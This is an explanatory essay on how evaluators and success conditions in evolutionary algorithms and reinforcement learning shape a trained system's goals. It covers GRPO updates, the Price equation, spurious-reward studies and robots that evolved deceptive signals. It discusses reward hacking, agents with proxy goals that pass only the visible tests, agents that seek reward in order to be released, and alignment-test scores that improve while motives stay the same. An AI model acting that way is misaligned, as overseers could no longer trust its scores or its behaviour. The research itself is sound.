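# How the choice of evaluator and the strictness of success conditions shape the goals of evolved and trained AI systems

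## Selection, evaluators and goals

Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning are two ways of making an AI system without writing out its behaviour by hand. In both, a computer generates many candidate behaviours, an evaluator scores them, and the procedure keeps or strengthens those that score well. The evaluator may be a formula, a person, a test program or another AI system, and its conditions for success may be loose or strict. The choice of evaluator and the strictness of the conditions both affect what the surviving systems pursue.

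Turing (1950) gave an early statement of the idea in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wanted a machine that could pass for a human in conversation. He estimated that programming an adult mind directly, at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, would take about sixty people fifty years, so he proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it. He did not expect the first "child machine" to be a good one, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. In his comparison with evolution, the structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the "judgment of the experimenter" corresponds to natural selection. He hoped this process would be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can choose a mutation to fix it instead of waiting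 for a random one.

Turing also envisaged a process inside each machine in which a reward signal would make the events just before it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal would make them less likely. Learning then becomes a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher "or some other criterion", and he thought that such a search probably has very many satisfactory solutions. He also expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what goes on inside the pupil. A teacher can therefore see that the pupil's behaviour is satisfactory without knowing which of the many solutions the pupil has found.

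In *Selection by consequences*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner (1984) described natural selection and operant conditioning (in which the events that follow a response strengthen it) as two kinds of a single causal process. He added that natural selection produces behaviour that works well only under conditions similar to those that selected it.

### One generation and one update

Evolution needs copying, variation and selection, and none of these depends on DNA. That is the starting point of Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. Their standard illustration is a legged robot that has to learn to walk. Suppose there are a hundred candidate controllers for it. One generation then goes as follows:

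1. Copy: the computer duplicates the data structure that encodes each parent controller.
2. Vary: it changes some elements of each copy at random.
3. Score: it runs every controller and measures how far the robot walks before it falls. This number is the controller's fitness, the score that decides how many offspring it leaves.
4. Keep: the controllers that travelled farthest become the parents of the next generation, and the rest disappear.

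Reinforcement learning usually works on a single neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network acts, the judge returns a reward, and the update makes well-rewarded behaviour more probable. A modern case is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on training a language model to reason. For each question the network writes 16 different answers. Each answer $o_i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm converts the rewards into scores relative to the group:

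$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Say that 4 of the 16 answers pass and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing answer scores about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Leaving out some terms that keep the steps small, the update to the parameters $\theta$ is then

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$$

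Here $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the network gives answer $o_i$ to question $q$, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that probability fastest. Answers with a positive score become more likely and answers with a negative score less likely. If all 16 answers pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to the update.

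The usual way to contrast the two methods is to say that evolution works with a population and blind variation, while reinforcement learning works with one network and a gradient. That is right as a first description, but there are methods in between. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained language models of up to 8 billion parameters with an evolution strategy, a type of evolutionary algorithm that pools its whole population into one parent after every generation. They made 30 copies of the model, added random noise $\varepsilon_n$ to all the parameters of each copy, and had every copy answer the same questions. They then standardised the rewards exactly as above, into scores $Z_n$, and moved the parent towards the noise that had scored well:

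$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{30}\sum_{n=1}^{30} Z_n \, \varepsilon_n$$

The two updates have the same form, but in reinforcement learning the randomness is in the answers one network writes, while in the evolution strategy it is in the parameters, and each copy answers deterministically. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the accuracy of one model with 3 billion parameters rose from 10.0% to 60.5% with the evolution strategy and to 32.5% with the best reinforcement learning run. Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model and used the same settings throughout for their own method, so the comparison does not obviously favour their method, though it covers only one type of puzzle.

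Varying the parameters blindly can take a lot of computation. The largest experiment in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) trained a small language model from scratch with a population of 1,048,576. It needed around 180 times the computing hours of a comparison model trained with gradients, and a population of 2 did much worse than the large ones. The method looks more practical for adjusting an existing model, and *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) covers models of up to 14 billion parameters.

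When mutations are small, even the line between blind variation and gradients blurs. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed about the simplest evolutionary procedure there is. Take one network with parameters $x$ and a loss $U(x)$, a number that is lower the better the network does. Add a little Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every parameter. Accept the change with probability $\min(1, e^{-\beta \Delta U})$, where $\Delta U$ is the resulting change in loss, and otherwise undo it. The procedure thus accepts every improvement and some deteriorations, fewer of them the larger $\beta$ is. In the limit of small mutations, and averaged over many runs, the parameters follow

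$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\nabla U(x)$$

which is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$. No step of the procedure computes a gradient, and it needs no population. The proof covers this simple scheme only. Populations whose members exchange material, or mutations that rewire the network, fall outside it.

Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning still differ in some ways. *13.2 Evolutionary Algorithms*, a textbook section by Poole and Mackworth, notes that an evolutionary algorithm judges a whole policy (a complete rule for what to do in each situation), whereas the reinforcement learning methods in their chapter learn after every action. This contrast is weaker in language model training, where a single reward for a finished answer covers every word in it. Qiu and colleagues report another difference that bears more directly on goals.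 When they trained models to give concise answers, reinforcement learning tended to drift into reward hacking (scoring well in a way the designers did not intend) unless they added a penalty against it. The evolution strategy showed no such tendency. They attribute this to the strategy optimising the average score of many models with similar parameters, since a trick that works only at one exact setting does badly on average. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is one task from a team with a method to promote.

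The similarities between these updates matter more for the question of goals. In all of them, the judge contributes only a score. Neither formula includes how the judge arrived at that score, so engineers can replace a scoring formula with a person, or a person with another model, without changing the rest of the procedure. The score also carries little information. Turing noted that if the teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed their total number. Sixteen pass-or-fail marks carry at most 16 bits, while each of the answers they grade could run to 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the first stage of the DeepSeek training. Training repeats this over a great many questions, but most of what the network does in any one answer still gets no score of its own.

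### A dog, a sofa and two goals

Suppose a dog likes to lie on the sofa, and its owner scolds it for doing so. The owner is the evaluator, the one who applies the selection criterion, which is to scold the dog if it is on the sofa and otherwise leave it alone. The success condition, the state that the evaluator counts as a pass, is that the dog is on the floor when the owner walks in. The owner actually wants a sofa without hair on it, so the dog's position at that moment is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the owner wants.

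After a month, the dog is on the floor every time the owner comes through the door. Its behaviour now fits at least two goals, staying off the sofa and staying out of trouble. In the sense that matters for trained systems, a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour keeps tending towards when its situation changes. Identifying a goal in this sense requires changing the situation, but not knowing what the dog feels or represents to itself. Both goals put the dog on the floor while the owner is at home, so more inspections at the door will not separate them. Leaving the dog alone for an afternoon might, because a warm hollow in the cushions when the owner returns would suggest that the dog was only staying out of trouble.

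The same ambiguity arises for software, where the evaluator often has several parts. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, consider a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a network that rates outputs. The agent might care about the reward itself. It might seek reward only as a means to a more distant goal, because a well-rewarded agent gets released and can then act in the world. Or it might have no overall aim, only a set of habits, such as satisfying tests where there are tests and pleasing the reward model elsewhere. Any of these agents would earn full reward in training if it were competent and, in the last case, if its habits covered every training situation. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the difference still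 matters because the agents behave differently after release, when the training signal no longer keeps their behaviour the same.

### Strict tests and accurate tests

Evaluators differ in stringency, meaning how hard the success condition is to meet and how small a share of candidates meets it. They also differ in accuracy, meaning how often their judgments match what their designers wanted. The two are easy to confuse because in daily life a hard exam is usually also a serious one.

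Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate programs can sort lists. One test runs every program on ten random lists. It passes all 50 working programs and 10 that were lucky, so it classifies 990 of the 1,000 correctly. A harder test requires the correct answer for one particular list within a microsecond. This test is twelve times as strict, passing only 5 programs, but all 5 have that answer stored and cannot sort.

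The harder test still judges 945 of 1,000 programs correctly, wrongly passing 5 and wrongly failing 50. But when passes are rare, an evaluator can be right about nearly all the programs it rejects even if every program it keeps is a mistake, and the next generation descends only from the programs it keeps. Whether a stricter test brings the survivors closer to what the designers wanted therefore depends on which programs pass it and how they do so.

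### Selection without a target

In every case so far, someone has wanted a particular result. Lehman and colleagues call this artificial selection and compare it to horse breeding, in which the breeder decides which animals mate in the hope of faster or smaller foals. The walking robot's fitness function makes the selection automatically, based on the researcher's attempt to write down an aim. Lehman and colleagues note that evolution often reveals a large gap between what researchers asked for and what they thought they were asking for.

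Other digital evolution experiments have no fitness function. Their organisms are small programs that compete for limited resources, such as processor time to copy their own code or storage space to write it in, and the only test is whether they survive long enough to copy themselves. Researchers use these open-ended systems mostly to study the principles of life and evolution, and seldom to build anything. Selection can still be more or less stringent, depending on how scarce resources are, but accuracy does not apply because nobody has specified a correct outcome.

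AI development selects models by an explicit criterion, the reward in training, and also by developers' decisions about which models to release, keep running or withdraw. No one writes those decisions down as a formula. For this reason, Mallen and Shlegeris define success as influence on the system's behaviour after release, and treat reward as one cause of that influence. They argue that selection can teach a system to seek anything that reliably goes along with being selected.

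Knowing the evaluator and how strict the success conditions are may not be enough to predict the goals of the systems that pass. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that where the reward is flawed, the motives that developers intended are not the ones that score best, which makes those motives less likely but doesn't rule them out. Good scores alone cannot show which motives a system has. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* extends this worry to safety testing, since training may improve a model's results on alignment tests without changing its underlying motives. The follow-up post acknowledges that the selection model leaves out a system's reflection on its own motives, which might turn out to be the dominant influence on them. It also expects something like culture to shape AI motives once systems can exchange and retain enough for one to form.

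## What a selection criterion acts on

An evaluator scores what a candidate does, so a goal affects selection only where it affects the score. Two candidates with different goals and the same scores leave equally many offspring. The reasoning behind an answer also matters only through its effect on the score. For example, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) reports that a model that answers "2" to every problem, with no working, is right on 2.69% of a common set of mathematics training problems. Those correct answers earn the same reward as a full derivation would, and the update reinforces whatever produced them.

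### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation for how much the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. It splits the change into a part that comes from selection and a remainder, for which *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) uses the name "environmental change". Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, applies it to organisms and learning algorithms alike. With $z$ for the trait, it reads

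$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

- $z$ is a number that describes one candidate. For a goal, let $z = 1$ if the candidate has the intended goal and $z = 0$ if it has a proxy goal. The average $\bar z$ is then the share of the population with the intended goal.
- $w$ is relative fitness, a candidate's number of offspring divided by the population's average number. It therefore averages 1.
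- $\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$, the covariance, is the average of $w \times z$ minus the average of $w$ times the average of $z$. It is positive if candidates with the intended goal leave more offspring than the rest.
- $\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$ covers changes in copying. $\Delta z$ is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring, and parents with more offspring count for more. If offspring always inherit the parent's goal, this term is zero.

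In a hypothetical population of coding agents, half have the intended goal of writing programs that work, and half have a proxy goal of writing programs that pass the tests they can see. Offspring inherit their parent's goal, and fitness, $w$, is the average score over many trials. If every agent scores 1 in every trial, then $w = 1$ for all of them, the covariance between fitness and goal is zero, and the share with the intended goal stays at 50% however long selection continues.

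Now let the evaluator add some hidden tests, so that agents with the proxy goal fail in 10% of trials. Their fitness is 0.9 and the population's average is 0.95, which gives relative fitnesses of 1/0.95 ≈ 1.053 for the intended goal and 0.9/0.95 ≈ 0.947 for the proxy. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.053 − 0.5 ≈ 0.026, so after one generation the share with the intended goal is 52.6%. If $p$ is this share and $p'$ the share one generation later, then

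$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{0.9}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The odds of the intended goal rise by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 11%, each generation. The goal's share of the population reaches 74% after 10 generations, 91% after 22, and more than 99% after 44. The rise is slower when the two goals lead to different scores less often. If the proxy failed in only 1% of trials, the share would take 458 generations to pass 99%.

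Imperfect copying changes the result. Suppose one in a hundred offspring of parents with the intended goal has the proxy goal instead, and the reverse never happens. The copying term is then negative and works against the covariance. The two cancel when the share with the intended goal reaches 90%, and the share stays there even though the evaluator is as good as before and selection continues.

A goal can also covary with the score without causing higher scores. If agents with the intended goal happened to write faster code, and the evaluator rewarded speed, the intended goal would spread as long as it stayed correlated with speed.

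Frank rewrites the covariance as the slope of fitness on the trait multiplied by the variance of the trait. In the example, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the population is evenly split and zero when every agent has the same goal. If one agent in 10,000 starts with the intended goal, the share of agents with that goal takes 132 generations to pass 99%, ignoring the considerable chance that this agent's line dies out early. If no agent starts with the intended goal and there is no mutation, the share stays at zero.

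As Frank stresses, the equation only rearranges the definition of a change in an average. It holds for every population but predicts nothing until someone finds out how goals affect scores.

### From a population to a single network

A network in reinforcement learning has no population, but Frank shows that the same equation covers it. As the members of a population become more and more alike, the slope of fitness on the trait turns into a gradient, and the population's average turns into a single set of parameters $\theta$. The general form is

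$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$$

where the force $f$ is the slope of performance, $M$ rescales the step, the bias $b$ collects systematic changes that don't come directly from performance, such as momentum, and $\xi$ is noise. Frank's earlier paper, *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015), had still listed a common geometric basis for selection and learning as an open problem.

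For a language model, the force is the policy gradient. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that the network gives answer $y$ to some question, and $r(y)$ the reward for it. Training tries to raise the average reward $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)$. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\; r(y)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

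The update in DeepSeek-R1's training estimates this sum from a sample of 16 answers. If every answer earns the same reward $r$, the gradient is $r$ times the gradient of $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)$, which is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. This matches the case of the coding agents that all scored 1.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an idealised version of the update that resembles evolution more closely. This version multiplies each old probability by $\exp(\eta A)$, where $A$ is the score relative to the group and $\eta$ is the step size, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The factor $\exp(\eta A)$ corresponds to fitness. If one option's $\eta A$ exceeds another's by 0.105, the ratio of its probability to the other's rises by a factor of 1/0.9, as in one generation of the coding agents.

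Developers often add a penalty for leaving the starting model, so that training doesn't ruin what the model could already do. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, include one in their training objective, for instance. In its simplest form, the aim is then to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the KL divergence, $\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. To find the best $\pi$, define

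$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this shows that the objective equals $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first part doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimum is therefore the starting probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled.

Under this formula, answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they started with. If a model begins with three answers from a proxy goal for every one from the intended goal, and the grader passes them all, the ratio at the optimum is still three to one. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, however large its reward. Such an answer also contributes nothing to the policy gradient, since $\pi_\theta(y)$ is a factor in every term of the sum.

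Language models rarely assign any answer a probability of exactly zero, so in practice sampling is the limit. Suppose one answer has a probability of one in a million and scores 1, while all others score 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, and the optimum gives this answer a probability of about 2%. But a run that samples 16 answers to each of 10,000 questions has only a 15% chance of producing such a rare behaviour even once, and the evaluator can't score it unless it appears.

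Both results assume that training can set the probability of each answer separately. In a real network, all answers share the same parameters, so reinforcing one also shifts the probability of similar ones, including some that the network has never produced. Mutation has a similar effect in evolution. Training and evolution can therefore produce new behaviour, usually close to behaviour that has already scored well, but they may fail to reach a high-scoring behaviour if all the intermediate behaviours score badly.

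### Rewards without information

A reward unrelated to the answers has an expected covariance of zero with every trait and gives a policy gradient of zero on average, so one would expect training on it to achieve nothing.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found otherwise. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that Alibaba built for mathematics, with the group-relative algorithm from the DeepSeek work, known as GRPO. From run to run they changed only the rule for giving the reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a test of 500 problems. After 300 steps it had gained as follows:

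| Rule for giving a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| It matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| It contains a formatted answer box with anything in it | 13.8 |

Rewarding one answer in a thousand at random eventually gave about as much gain as a fair coin flip did, but there was no gain when no answers were rewarded. Models from other families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, mostly stayed about the same or got worse under the random and wrong-answer rewards.

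Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to a behavior that the Qwen model already had. Although it could not run code, it wrote Python in 65% of its answers and then wrote out the supposed result itself. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, much more often than its answers in ordinary language. Under the random reward, the share of answers containing code rose as high as 95.6%. Part of the effect appeared without training. When the researchers made the model open every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. Code use does not explain all of the gain, though. When the researchers withheld the reward from answers containing Python, the answer-box reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward still gave its full gain on MATH-500.

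Shao and colleagues favour clipping as the explanation for how coin-toss rewards can push a model in a consistent direction. Clipping is a rule in GRPO that stops the update from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion, say 20%. Wu and colleagues give the arithmetic. A token with a probability of 0.5 hits the ceiling at 0.6. For a token at 0.85 the ceiling would be 1.02, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so clipping never limits its rise. Random pushes then add up to a drift towards whatever the model was already likely to write. In Frank's scheme this drift belongs to the bias, since no force acts on average. Without clipping the steady improvement disappeared, although single runs still rose or fell by chance. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper, but in the abstract of February 2026 they present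 clipping as the explanation and add that such gains don't reflect a real improvement in ability.

Wu and colleagues suspected instead that the Qwen model had already been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for a Llama model, and it answered 53.6% of these truncated problems correctly. On a newer set of problems, it completed none. They then generated fresh arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards steadily improved performance, random rewards made training unstable with little or no gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined performance.

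The memorisation is hard to dispute, and it weakens any conclusion from this model on this test. The arithmetic experiment less clearly settles the cause, because long sums with many decimal places may leave less room to improve by switching to a better habit. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of memorised answers to particular layers of the network, but it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what the paper is trying to show.

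The gains may also look large partly because the starting point was poor. Wu and colleagues found that the original Qwen model did much better without the official chat template, the fixed text that wraps each question, and that much of the apparent gain only brought the model back to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least beat the original model with a good prompt, which needs no training.

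Contamination does not fully explain the gains from random rewards, since Chen and colleagues also report them in Llama and QwQ models. They calculate that clipping has too small an effect to teach a model anything, and point instead to the strength of the starting model. A model that is usually right produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident, so random rewards do it less harm.

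*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea with two saved versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of its general training and one from shortly afterwards, when training had moved to more selective data. Both versions learned from the same written answers with the same random rewards, so neither could benefit from better answers. Over 16 runs on the later version's answers, the later version still gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. Leaked answers are an unlikely cause because the problems were synthetic.

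In one run by Mao and colleagues, the later version's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain in that group of runs was only 4.5 points. Best-run figures need some care, because picking the best run afterwards requires a test with the right answers, which brings an accurate evaluator back in. The averages don't have this problem. Mao and colleagues also trained a slightly later version still on prompts with random tokens in place of a problem. When the usual instruction to solve a maths problem still surrounded the tokens, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. With random tokens alone, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

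*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy verifiers, treats the mechanism as an open question because the competing studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping. The studies agree that the starting model can affect the outcome of training more than the information in the reward does. This is also true when the reward is correct. Mao and colleagues trained two versions of OLMo 2 with the same correct reward. Both initially solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems, but their best runs ended at 8.5% and 55%. A developer who looks only at scores before and after training may credit the evaluator with an improvement that came largely from the starting model. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends also training with a meaningless reward and comparing the results.

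### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that try to maximise their reward, although textbooks usually describe them that way. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. This definition concerns the agent's choices, so it applies whether or not the agent represents reward internally. Critics dispute most of his premises.

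He starts from the fact that reward physically changes the network. Sam Ringer made the same point by following a training run from the model's side. The model acts, the run stops, the algorithm alters the parameters, and the model acts again without ever receiving a reward. Kaj Sotala made the corresponding point about evolution, where fitness measures how strongly selection favoured a trait, and selection favoured particular adaptations. The policy gradient supports both points. In each term, $r(y)$ sets only the size and sign of the step, and the rest comes from behaviour that actually occurred.

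This does not describe every algorithm. Many systems train a second network to predict reward, and it often shares parameters with the network that acts. AlphaZero, a program for chess and Go, searches for moves with the best estimated chance of winning. A developer can also optimise the score directly by sampling many answers from a language model and keeping the one that a reward model rates highest. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly without learning a model of its consequences. This restriction is significant, but the essay still covers GRPO and related methods.

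Turner's next premise is that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so the update strengthens its tendency to deal with rubbish. If it later learns about the button, it won't have been rewarded for trying to get the button pressed. Turner grants that if a robot already acted on thoughts about reward, those thoughts would be strengthened. But he sees no reason to expect such thoughts early on, just as he sees no reason to expect a robot working in a blue room to think about keeping the wall blue.

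The main counterexample comes from meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn. A simple network trained to choose between two levers, where only the left one gives a reward, learns to pull the left lever. If the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one until further training slowly corrects it. A network with a memory can be trained by the same method while it sees its past rewards and the rewarded lever changes from time to time. After training, this network switches levers after a few failures, with no further change to its parameters. It tracks reward even though the training rule contains no concept of pursuing it.

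The lever game example refutes any general claim that policy gradients cannot produce reward-following systems. But it doesn't quite meet Turner's definition, because the game has no task separate from the reward. Applying the definition requires a case where the agent can get the reward or complete the task, but not both.

Turner also rejects the argument that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce agents that want it. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, selecting for reward selects equally for reaching red objects. This follows from the Price equation, in which traits that always occur together have the same covariance with fitness. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but few people make it their aim in life. In the video game CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end kept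 running to the right when researchers moved it.

Turner's critics also cite evolution, which has no foresight yet produced people who can plan many moves ahead to win a game of Go. A process that doesn't aim at something may still produce things that do. This is a fair objection to inferring from the training rule alone that no trained system will pursue reward, but it doesn't refute Turner's narrower claim that the selection argument is too weak to support its conclusion.

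Another argument for reward optimisation comes from theorems showing that some algorithms find the behaviour with the highest reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how good each situation is, and passes the value of a rewarding situation back, step by step, to the situations that lead to it. In Turner's hypothetical example, an agent that meets the theorem's conditions ends up travelling to the other side of the world to take a hugely rewarding drug. Real agents don't meet those conditions, because an agent that had to try every action would soon destroy itself.

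However, a capable agent may be able to predict the drug's effect without trying it. Some critics therefore accept Turner's argument for simple agents but reject it for capable ones, which they expect to choose actions by predicted reward, and to do so more consistently as their predictions improve. Turner expects foresight to help an agent protect the goals it already has. An agent that cares about clearing up rubbish can foresee that pressing its own reward button would make it care about the button instead, so it avoids pressing it. Who is right depends on what the agent cares about by the time it can reason this way, and on whether its plans aim at predicted reward or at something else.

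De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, takes a position between the two for natural agents such as people. On his view, reward signals are evidence about an underlying quantity that the mind tries to maximise, much as light on the retina is evidence about distance. Someone who knows that a signal is artificial can discount it like an optical illusion, so a rational agent of this kind has no reason to press the button. But it learns the right target only if the signals aren't systematically misleading. For example, it would learn the wrong target if the real target were healthy eating and the signal were sugar.

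Misleading signals also matter for Turner's argument. Suppose that half of the coding agents want the reward and half want to write working programs. If the evaluator is always accurate, both groups score 1 and selection gives the reward optimisers no advantage. If it wrongly fails good programs in 10% of trials and a trick gets round the error, the reward optimisers still score 1 while the others average 0.9. As in the earlier example, the reward optimisers then make up 99% of the population after 44 generations. This requires some reward optimisers to exist already, which Turner thinks unlikely early in training. He also says that he had not analysed training that starts from a language model, and a model that has read about tests and graders may well be able to reason about reward from the start.

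## Fitness measured by formula in evolved systems

In most artificial evolution, the evaluator is a formula that a program applies to every candidate in the same way. Researchers can therefore change one part of the formula, keep everything else fixed, and compare what evolves.

### Selecting robots and selecting colonies

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) compared two rules for choosing parents among simulated foraging robots. Ten robots at a time shared an arena three metres square with one source of food and one of poison. Both sources glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range, by sensing the shade of the paper underneath. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot on the food gained a point and a robot on the poison lost one. Robots could also switch on a blue light that others could see. Using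 the light did not directly lower a robot's score, but drawing a crowd to the food did, because at most eight of the ten robots could feed at once and they sometimes pushed each other away.

A neural network with 30 connections controlled each robot. In the first generation the connections were random, so the robots had no built-in strategy for moving or finding food and no set response to blue light.

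A robot's performance was its total points over ten one-minute trials, and a colony's performance was the average over its members. In half of the experiments, the best 200 of the 1,000 robots in the population became parents. In the other half, all 200 robots in the best 20 colonies became parents. Both rules keep a fifth of the population, so they are equally stringent. Under each rule, colonies consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. Floreano and colleagues ran each of the four combinations 20 times for 500 generations. They also ran control colonies with the blue lights disabled to measure how much signalling affected performance.

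| Parents | Colony members | Where robots signalled | Foraging compared with no lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All robots from the best colonies | Clones | Near the food in 12 runs, near the poison in 8 | Better |
| The best individual robots | Clones | Near the food or, less reliably, near the poison | Better |
| All robots from the best colonies | Unrelated | Near the food or, less reliably, near the poison | Better |
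| The best individual robots | Unrelated | Far from the food | Worse |

Even among clones under colony selection, where both the rule and the colonies favoured cooperation, chance decided which signals evolved. Some populations lit up at the food and approached blue light. Others lit up at the poison and, in seven of the eight runs, avoided blue light. Signalling at the food worked better, with an average performance of 259.6 against 197.0. But no population changed from one system to the other in the last 200 generations, because a change in either the signal or the response would have destroyed the communication that already worked. In the two mixed treatments, robots that detected poison gave the poison signal only about a fifth of the time, against 82.3% for clones under colony selection, and four populations switched to signalling at the food.

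When the researchers selected the best individuals from colonies of unrelated robots, the robots evolved deceptive signals. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this happened in two stages. In the first, robots flashed at random, but because they gathered at the food, blue light was most concentrated there, and robots that approached it found food more often. In the second, once most robots were attracted to blue light, a robot that lit up far from the food drew competitors away and had more room to feed when it reached the food. In all 20 runs the robots evolved to signal far from the food. In 17 of them they were still attracted to blue light, although the attraction had weakened over the last 200 generations. Attraction to blue light also evolved in a separate experiment that forced robots to flash at random, which supports the first stage of the explanation.

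"Deceptive" here describes the signals' effect and does not imply that such a small network intends to deceive. When unrelated robots could signal, selecting those with the most points left colonies worse off than if they had no lights at all. This is a problem for a designer who wants colonies that forage well, because colony performance is the average of the robots' points and selecting the highest scorers may seem a sensible way to raise it.

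Selecting whole colonies does not always work better, however. With the lights disabled, unrelated robots under colony selection foraged worst of the four groups. Floreano and colleagues attribute such differences to how efficiently selection worked in each treatment. These robots likely did worst because every member of a good colony became a parent, including its poor foragers, so a robot's own skill had little effect on whether it reproduced.

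### Altruism and Hamilton's rule

Why relatedness matters so much follows from the Price equation. Suppose a robot that has collected food can keep it or give it away. Keeping it is worth $c$ to the robot, and giving it away is worth $b$ to the rest of its group in total. Let $z_i$ be the share of its food that robot $i$ gives away, and $\bar z_{-i}$ the average share that its group-mates give away. If all robots collect equally well, and apart from a scaling factor, fitness is

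$$w_i = \text{constant} - c\,z_i + b\,\bar z_{-i}$$

The covariance between fitness and generosity is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = (rb - c)\,\mathrm{Var}(z), \qquad r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\bar z_{-i},\, z_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

Relatedness, $r$, measures how strongly a robot's generosity predicts that of its group-mates. It is 1 in a group of clones and 0 in a group put together at random. Generosity spreads if $rb > c$, a rule the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964.

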